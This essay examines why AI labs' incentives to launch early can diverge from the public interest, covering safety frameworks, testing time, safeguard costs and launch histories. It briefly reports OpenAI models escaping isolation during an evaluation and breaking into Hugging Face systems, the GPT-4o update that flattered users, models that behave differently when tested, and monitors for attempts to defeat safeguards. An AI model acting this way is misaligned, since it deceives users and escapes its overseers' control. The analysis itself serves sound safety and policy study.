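# Incentive conflicts in AI launches: speed to market, the cost of safety, and who gains and who bears the risk

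## How an AI launch is decided, and why private and public interests can differ

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing code or operating a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier labs. A launch, or release, makes a model or one of its features available to people outside the company. The company usually chooses the date. Launching earlier brings in revenue and benefits users sooner, but it leaves less time to find faults and add safeguards, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as filters on dangerous requests. The company receives much of the gain from launching early, while a large part of any harm falls on other people.

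### From training to launch

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, divides AI development into roughly the following stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first gather and clean data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and alternate this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with the other parts of a product, such as a chat window, web access and filters, and deploy it inside the company or to customers. They continue to monitor and fix it after deployment.

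Safety questions come up well before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's precautions into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage. During research, the model stays in computing environments cut off from the internet because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself.

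Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before, or without, a public launch. OpenAI's staff use models for real work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests a model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its actions. For external deployment, OpenAI runs further evaluations and automated attacks on the model, and it also brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

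A limited release, which gives a model first or only to selected users, is a common step between the two. OpenAI offers its strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences only to experts it has vetted, according to 日本時事新聞. Bengio and colleagues note that a staged release like this leaves a company more options if misuse or unexpected harm appears.

The internal stage can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a few of its staff tried a model trained for long-running tasks and saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

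Outsiders can also suffer harm before any launch. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. 日本時事新聞 reports that a research model OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. Delaying a launch therefore doesn't remove all the risk, and the company can still use the model in the meantime. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated from a chart by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic's internal models were on average ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. Brinton wants labs to do their internal research only with models they have released, partly because the lag hides progress from the public.

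### Who decides, and by what rules

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or launches it. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, where they set their thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. Most such commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) describes its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that way. Governments are starting to set legal requirements too, and OpenAI (2026) has published a second framework to show how its practices fit new ones in California and the European Union.

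OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds in the company's main framework. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. High models need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development, regardless of launch plans. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

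Astra, a model that OpenAI was developing in the summer of 2026, shows how such a rule can affect a launch months in advance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It expanded testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for deployment, with its largest planned run still on hold. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

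The public learns about a model's risks mainly from its system card, the report a company publishes on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also writes Risk Reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that these go further than system cards because they assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for going ahead. They also estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other models. If Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some board members, must approve.

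These checks are real, and some are separate from the product teams, but nearly everyone who takes part in the decision works for the company or helps govern it. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

### Costs that fall on others

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Pollution is the usual example, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) compares many potential AI harms to it. In one of the report's examples, someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm and may never have used the system.

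Their 2026 edition treats this as a market failure, where the pursuit of profit leads to a worse result for society than another choice would have. Companies have less reason to invest in preventing a harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a million people each lose a few dollars to better-written scams, few will bother to complain to a lab. A harm that appears three years after a launch won't reduce the sales managers are looking at now. And when nobody can tell which model helped an attacker, no particular company loses customers over it.

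The strength of these effects in AI is less certain. Bengio and colleagues write only that market dynamics "may" create the mismatch, and the 2025 edition says that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking. Both sources rely mainly on economic theory and experience from other fields.

Markets also give companies some reason to make products safe, because customers avoid products they know to be dangerous. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from this accepted view, but adds that the incentive weakens when buyers cannot find out how safe a product is, and that harm to people who are not customers remains an externality. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the business market mathematically. Firms that build on an AI model pay for some of its safety failures, so they will pay higher fees for a safer one, and the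 provider earns money by improving safety. A company therefore usually bears some of the harm, but these fees reflect only what failures cost the firms that pay them.

A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit from entering a market before rivals, and it makes a week's delay cost more than a week's sales. A collective-action problem arises when parties each act in their own interest and produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have agreed on. Labs would face one if they all preferred a slower schedule but each would lose too much by slowing down alone. Private and public interests can also differ when a company has no rivals, which is the simplest case.

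### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a finished model and no competitors. Each week of delay costs the company $25 million in profit and costs users $25 million in consumer surplus, the value they get from a product beyond what they pay for it. More testing before the launch lowers the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The first week of testing lowers expected harm by $160 million, the second by $80 million, and each later week by half as much as the week before.

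| Week of testing | Expected harm avoided ($ million) | Company's part of that, at 10% | Profit lost | Profit and user benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 16 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 25 | 50 |

A company that bears 10% of the harm compares the third column with the fourth. The first week of delay would save it $16 million but cost it $25 million, so it launches at once. For society as a whole, the relevant columns are the second and the last. Each of the first two weeks of delay is worth its $50 million cost, but the third is not, so the best delay for society is two weeks. A company that bore all the harm but ignored what users lose from the delay would compare the second column with the fourth and wait three weeks.

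One rule covers all three cases. Wait an nth week if

s × H(n) > P + a × U

Here H(n) is the expected harm that the nth week of testing removes, in this example 160 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ million dollars. P is the profit lost in a week, U is the users' lost benefit, and s is the share of the harm that the decision-makers count. The value of a is 1 if they count the users' loss and 0 if they don't. The first company has s = 0.1 and a = 0, society has s = 1 and a = 1, and the last company has s = 1 and a = 0.

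Launching immediately is a much larger mistake for society than waiting three weeks. Compared with waiting two weeks, an immediate launch preserves $100 million in profit and user benefit but adds $240 million in expected harm, leaving society $140 million worse off. The company gains $26 million because it keeps $50 million in profit and bears only $24 million of the added expected harm. Waiting three weeks instead of two costs society $10 million.

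In this example, the company receives half the value of an earlier launch, so its choice would match society's exactly if it also bore half the harm. Making it bear all the harm would overcorrect. Because the example counts in whole weeks, any share of the harm between about 32% and 62% produces the two-week wait.

A company does not always launch too early. If the first week of testing removed only $40 million of expected harm, society would also want the model launched immediately. If harms were ten times as large as in the table, even the company that bears 10% of them would wait three weeks, though society would prefer five.

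### The numbers nobody has

In practice H(n) is the hardest number to find. A lab can count the tests it ran in a week, but it can't easily estimate how much harm they prevented. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons. Many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. Models with good scores can also have faults that appear only in use. In one study, models that researchers tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as more reliable models. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. If testers find nothing in a week, the model may be safe, or the tests may have missed its faults.

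The steady halving is a simplification too. Testing might turn up little for two weeks and then find a serious flaw in the third.

The company's share of the harm, s, depends on how customers and the press react, and on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. U never appears in the company's accounts because it is the value that users did not pay for. The company can estimate P better than anyone else, but its estimate still depends on guesses about what rivals will do. The people who might bear the harm know even less, because developers often don't disclose what went wrong in development or how a model performed in internal tests.

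### No bad intentions needed, and delay has costs

A company can follow the rule without malice or even carelessness. The first company in the example may have honest managers who know every figure in the table, but it still launches at once if they count only the company's own gains and losses. Managers can choose to count more, which means a higher s in the formula. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though this is a leader's account of his own company. He still calls the commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom "very real".

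The same essay gives reasons to think that delay is not always beneficial. Amodei expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty, and thinks that well-directed AI systems will be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. If he is right, U may be large, and some of the benefit of an early launch goes to people who are not users. Delay can therefore harm non-users, as haste can harm scam victims. For example, a patient may receive a treatment later because a research tool was released later.

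Extra weeks of the same tests may also be a poor use of time. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model by letting a few people use it, after its existing evaluations had missed them. If failures are typically found this way, a limited release can lower expected harm faster than another week of laboratory testing, and the people included in it don't have to wait for access.

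## What a company gains from launching early

In the worked example, each week of delay cost the company $25 million. A real lab would have to estimate that figure from the new customers, revenue, investment, recruits, user data and publicity from a top ranking that an earlier launch would bring. Some of these gains would only be postponed by a delay, since a customer who would have paid in May might pay in June instead. The company loses the gain if the customer has signed up with a rival by June. A first-mover advantage exists only if customers often do this and stay with the rival.

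### New customers and the cost of switching

A customer is worth more to a company if leaving is difficult. A firm that builds software on one model has to retest that software when it switches to another. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can draw on a person's earlier conversations, and a user who switches to a rival loses that benefit. When switching is difficult, the first company to win a customer can expect to keep them.

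*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared how much developers used the leading models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering access to hundreds of models, in the 20 days before and after several launches. After Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell very little. Most early users were apparently existing Anthropic customers upgrading. New Sonnet models tended to cost about the same as old ones, so an upgrade by itself brought in little extra money. The launch may still have stopped some customers from leaving later, but a 40-day comparison can't show that.

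Other launches brought in new business. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not a frontier model, seems to have added to total use without taking any from other models. Use of Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from Elon Musk's xAI, also grew without an immediate drop in the use of its rivals, though its growth cut Google's and Anthropic's shares of the total. None of these comparisons has a control group, so other events in the same weeks could have affected the results.

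It is harder to tell how likely customers are to stay with a supplier. In Microsoft's records of its business customers up to June 2025, more than half of the firms used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several gave one of them over 90% of their work. An AI company therefore has good reason to try to become a firm's main supplier. But a firm can use one model at a time and still switch models every few months. The records also contain little evidence about firms switching between labs, because OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models in them.

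### Revenue, investors and recruits

OpenAI's finances show how much a frontier lab can need revenue. Its revenue rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, helped by demand for its newer models, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report on investor documents. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in the second quarter. The third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay. These figures imply that revenue grew by about $3.3 billion between the two quarters and costs by about $4.1 billion.

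Much of the money goes on computing power. In 2025 OpenAI committed to spending up to $1.4 trillion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reprinted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI takes in about $770 million a week. If a new model raised that by 5%, each week of delay would postpone about $38 million in sales, before subtracting the cost of running the model. The actual effect of any one launch isn't public.

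A finished model also loses value while its launch is delayed. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's ability fell about a thousandfold in two years, or about 25% a month if the fall was steady. Makers of closed models, which outsiders can't download and run, rarely cut a model's price after launch. They tend to release a better model at a similar price instead, so their income depends on releasing new models.

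Investors have to cover a company's costs until its sales can, and a launch is one way to persuade them that the company is keeping up. They also notice when a company falls behind. In October 2026, OpenAI reported annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) of about $50 billion. This was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), and it fuelled speculation about a bubble. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, so weak sales could be especially expensive now. It is much less clear how much investment depends on a launch date, rather than on the model or the company's general prospects.

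There is even less evidence that launching early helps a company recruit. AI researchers often want to work on the most advanced models, and a company that investors think is winning can offer them shares that look more valuable. The $2.6 billion in a single quarter gives some idea of how much OpenAI relies on such pay. But an early product launch may not impress researchers. The *Journal* report in Low describes a long-running tension at OpenAI between leaders who wanted more resources for ChatGPT and researchers who prioritized artificial general intelligence, AI that could outthink people at almost all tasks. OpenAI had used that goal to attract its most talented researchers.

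### How often companies launch

New models now come out often. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1, and followed it with GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 on 5 March. Google DeepMind was faster in the autumn of 2026, releasing four versions of Gemini 4 in seven weeks: Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Across the market, Demirer and colleagues counted 253 models on OpenRouter in January 2025 and 651 in December, or about eight new ones a week. Most came from makers of open models, which anyone can download.

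Frequent launches can increase or reduce what a company loses by delaying a model. Each launch gives customers another chance to compare suppliers, so a company that misses a month may miss a round of buying decisions. But a company that launches monthly can delay one model and keep selling another that is only a few weeks old. It then loses only the difference in value between the two, which will often be small.

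### Rankings and the approval of users

LM Arena is a public website where visitors ask two models the same question and pick the answer they prefer. The votes produce a ranking that the industry watches closely. When Google's Gemini 3 passed OpenAI's models there in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

OpenAI collects the same kind of judgement from its own users. According to the *Journal* report in Low, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on their choices. Early versions of the model showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but one that OpenAI entered anonymously on LM Arena did far better than expected. The finished model reached first place with record scores in May 2024. It also increased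 the number of daily ChatGPT users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump, but the report gives no figure.

A company that launches early and gains many users gets more data for its next model. Users' choices between answers show which one they like at first sight. A model can improve a great deal on that measure without becoming much better at hard problems, as GPT-4o did. Some staff had warned that relying too much on such data could make the model unsafe. A company can also collect some of this data without a full launch. OpenAI tested GPT-4o anonymously before its release, and later tested GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter under the name "Optimus Alpha".

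A top ranking brings attention, but many customers don't need the top model. Demirer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, about 90% of use on OpenRouter went to models that scored roughly 0.6 or less on a combined index of benchmarks, when the best model scored more than 0.7. Programmers favoured models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translations mostly chose much weaker and cheaper ones.

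### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o shows what can happen when user approval decides a launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the events in unusual detail. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. In this kind of training, developers score a model's answers on several measures and adjust the model to produce more high-scoring answers. OpenAI added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company later concluded that together they had weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

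Before launch, OpenAI ran its standard automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The company had also trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups. If the model had learned to do this by flattering users, the flattery would improve its test results.

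The expert testers, experienced model designers who spent time talking to the model, were less happy with it. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI also had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease among its experts. It launched because users in the trial had responded well, and afterwards called the decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the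 previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account mentions no rival or deadline, so this is weak evidence that companies rush, but better evidence that they can measure the wrong thing. The A/B test measured whether people would like the product and keep using it, which is close to the company's own gain. It revealed little about the harm that another week of testing might have prevented. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

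The commercial pressure continued. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Scores of users complained that it was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

### Two "code reds"

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had already offered its own chatbot, LaMDA, to a small number of people. LaMDA could have rivalled ChatGPT, but worries about false and biased answers had made large companies cautious about a public launch. In December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red".

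An internal presentation that *The New York Times* obtained is the clearest evidence of what changed. According to the newspaper's report, which Deccan Herald republished in January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the search chatbot, but Google set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hate and misinformation rather than prevent them. The presentation also described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in a release.

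Quartz reports that Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. That month Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, overruled a risk assessment by her own team, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Gennai said that a group of senior leaders had judged a limited, experimental launch appropriate, with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. The fast pace continued after the launch. Victor reports in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, citing people on the team, that legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day, and that a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. Much of this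 comes from unnamed employees, but the presentation is strong evidence that a rival's launch changed Google's standards as well as its schedule.

Three years later the positions had reversed. On 1 December 2025, after Google launched Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI that was to last eight weeks. OpenAI delayed advertising, shopping features and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, all of which it had been counting on for revenue (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025, *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*). It moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT instead.

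Accounts differ on whether the alarm also hurried GPT-5.2, which came out ten days later. Some employees asked for more time to improve the model and executives overruled them, according to the *Journal* report in Low. The report doesn't say that their concerns were about safety. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in the works for many months and that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for the date. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which supports Simo's account because the model must have existed before the alarm. Both accounts could be true, since a finished model can still benefit from another month of work.

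In his memo, written seven months after the GPT-4o rollback, Altman also asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it balances these signals with expert review and safety systems, and that it had changed its training to keep them from having too much influence.

### Does being first pay?

Business researchers used to think that pioneers, the first companies to sell a new kind of product, usually kept a large share of the market. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that this belief came partly from flawed methods. Earlier studies had surveyed only companies that still existed, so they missed pioneers that had failed. They also relied on companies' own accounts of their history, and a successful company may come to believe that it was first. Golder and Tellis instead used accounts written as each market developed, covering about 500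 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the average pioneer's market share was only about 10%. The companies that became early leaders did much better, although they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

This finding is about the creation of new markets, so it applies better to ChatGPT than to GPT-5.2, which was an upgrade in an existing market. ChatGPT's record is mixed. Its lead among the general public lasted at least three years. In November 2025 its website had 5.8 billion visits, more than four times Gemini's 1.35 billion, according to Kahn and colleagues. But Gemini was growing while ChatGPT's visits fell slightly. In business sales, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had already overtaken OpenAI, with a 40% share to OpenAI's 27% and Google's 21%. OpenAI disputes those figures and points out that Menlo is an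 investor in Anthropic.

Google's recovery also shows that a late company can win customers through its existing products. Nine of Google's products have more than a billion users each, and the economist Ajay Agrawal told Kahn and colleagues that people were moving to Gemini partly because Google had built it into everything. Being late did not protect Google from mistakes, however. In 2024, its image generator produced absurd historical pictures and Gemini recommended glue as a pizza topping. These mistakes made many people doubt the company, but by the end of 2025 its models were again among the best.

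The most capable AI models now keep their lead for much less time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each stayed ahead of all other models for roughly a year, according to Demirer and colleagues, but from about April 2024 the lead changed more often. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 took the lead and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro soon replaced it, each with a small improvement. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, then improved on earlier models by about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Several more reasoning models followed, with smaller gains.

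Customers on OpenRouter switch almost as quickly. In 2025 the most-used model typically held its position for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of all use, up from about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Customers probably switch more readily on OpenRouter than elsewhere, because it is designed to make switching easy and many of its users are young software companies. A bank that has spent a year approving one supplier will not switch as readily.

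A delay uses up a larger share of a company's lead when leads are short. Suppose a rival will launch a better model on a fixed date. If that date is 12 weeks after the company's planned launch, a four-week delay uses up a third of its time in front, compared with a thirteenth if the date is a year away. However, when leads are short, a company that misses its turn will soon have another, and many customers have shown that they will come back for a better model. A few weeks' head start on an upgrade is therefore probably worth a few weeks of extra sales and attention, plus whatever the company earns later from the minority of customers who arrive in that time and stay.

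## What safety costs: time, staff, computing power and withheld features

The largest cost of making a model safer may be a few weeks of lost sales. Tests and monitoring also use staff and chips that could be improving the product. Filters block some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, and companies sometimes decide not to launch a feature or a whole model they have finished. Companies rarely publish figures for any of this. The known figures range from about 1% of the computing power needed to run a model to a delay of six weeks or more for a lab's next model.

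### Time for testing

Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it in March 2023. Two years later, some had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, people familiar with the work told Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, April 2025). Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. If so, a few days of testing would probably have missed them.

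OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations faster, that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks and that it had struck a good balance between speed and care. Automation does save time when a test consists of thousands of questions with known answers, but it helps less when a biologist has to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon. The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair, because GPT-4's capabilities were much less familiar when it was tested and OpenAI's testers had fewer ready-made tests. The drop in testing time from six months to days therefore overstates the loss of scrutiny, though some was very likely lost.

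Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days with a model where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and usage limits stop them from finishing large evaluations before launch.

Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which a model must find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. Canal said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty. OpenAI takes in that much revenue in less than half an hour, but a small evaluation company can't easily afford it.

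Longer testing doesn't have to delay a launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, mainly because a model can already cause harm at that stage. A six-week evaluation that starts six weeks before the model is finished would not delay the launch, although testers would have to repeat some of it on the final version. The obstacle is access, because testers depend on companies' goodwill to see unreleased models and so have to "stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios.

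### Computing power and wrongful refusals

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one of the few safeguards with published costs. They are programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. One checks what the user writes, and another checks the answer as the model produces it. They are meant to stop people from using Claude to help build chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic has used classifiers of this kind since it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

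In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an unprotected and a protected model on 10,000 prompts designed to get forbidden answers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against the protected one. An earlier prototype had refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. The improved version still added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

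A successor, which Anthropic's researchers describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), is much cheaper. A light check, based partly on the model's own internal activity, screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The added cost of a two-step system like this is

c + p × d

Here c is the cost of the light check, d the cost of the full check, and p the share of exchanges that get the full check. As an invented example, suppose the light check adds 0.5% to the computing bill, the full check would add 25% if run on every exchange, and 2% of exchanges get it. The whole system then adds 1%. Anthropic estimates that the successor also adds about 1%. The successor refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

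OpenAI's monitoring of its own research works on the same principle but costs more. Since August 2026, detectors have inspected the internal activity of its most capable models as they produce each token (a word or part of a word). The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools.

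| Safeguard | Added computing power | Effect on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Their successor, 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% refused |
| OpenAI's research monitoring, 2026 | About 20% of the computing it monitors | None, because it watches internal work |

The 20% figure applies only to the model use that OpenAI monitors, and OpenAI notes that it varies widely between tasks. If monitored use made up 30% of the company's computing, the total would rise by 6%.

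OpenAI will not charge customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, so it has to supply the money and the chips itself. Chips are scarce. In September 2026, demand for its new Astra model was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. When a company has more customers than it can serve, monitoring uses chips that could otherwise have produced revenue or research.

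Wrongful refusals are likely to be a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in weapons research. Few ordinary users ask how to make a nerve agent, but security staff search software for flaws every day, and their requests can look just like an attacker's. OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A wrongful refusal could leave a hospital or bank with an unfixed flaw.

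### Staff moved from other work

Both leading labs moved many people to safety and security work in 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says OpenAI assigned 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. They also used Astra to search those systems for weaknesses and help fix them.

Anthropic indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and in November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they came mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for customers.

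Pay is probably the smaller part of what a company gives up when it moves engineers to safety work. If 100 engineers cost an average of $1 million each a year, which is only a guess, the total would be $100 million. Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, could pay that far more easily than it could hire 100 more people who know how to train a frontier model. The main loss is therefore the work those engineers would have done on the next model. Some of that loss may be temporary, because tools for finding a model's faults can also help the people who build models.

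### Features and models that companies hold back

OpenAI built a watermark for text written by ChatGPT but didn't launch it. The watermark slightly changes how the model chooses words, leaving a pattern invisible to readers that a detector can find. Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents they described, it was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text.

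In a worldwide survey OpenAI conducted in April 2023, supporters of a detection tool outnumbered opponents four to one. But in a separate survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% expected such a tool to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. OpenAI also worried about how the tool would affect people who use AI to write in a second language.

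Survey answers don't reliably predict how many users would actually leave, but they do show the conflict. Teachers and readers would get much of the benefit of a watermark, while OpenAI would lose the customers. Google did deploy a text watermark in Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked answers and found no meaningful difference in quality, so a watermark needn't make answers worse. But OpenAI's users seem to have objected to being detected, which Google's comparison did not measure.

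Holding back a whole model can cost much more. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, and participants could pay for more afterwards. Anthropic gave up most of the model's market, at least for a time, but still had some customers and learned how they used it.

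OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for Astra, withholding the strongest cyber features from most users but planning a broad launch for the rest of the model. Fortune (2026) reports that a small group of organisations got the features first, and that the company said it would expand access once it was confident that Astra could help defenders without making misuse too easy. Withholding one ability is cheaper than withholding a model because the company can sell everything else. This approach works only if the safeguards can separate that ability from the others.

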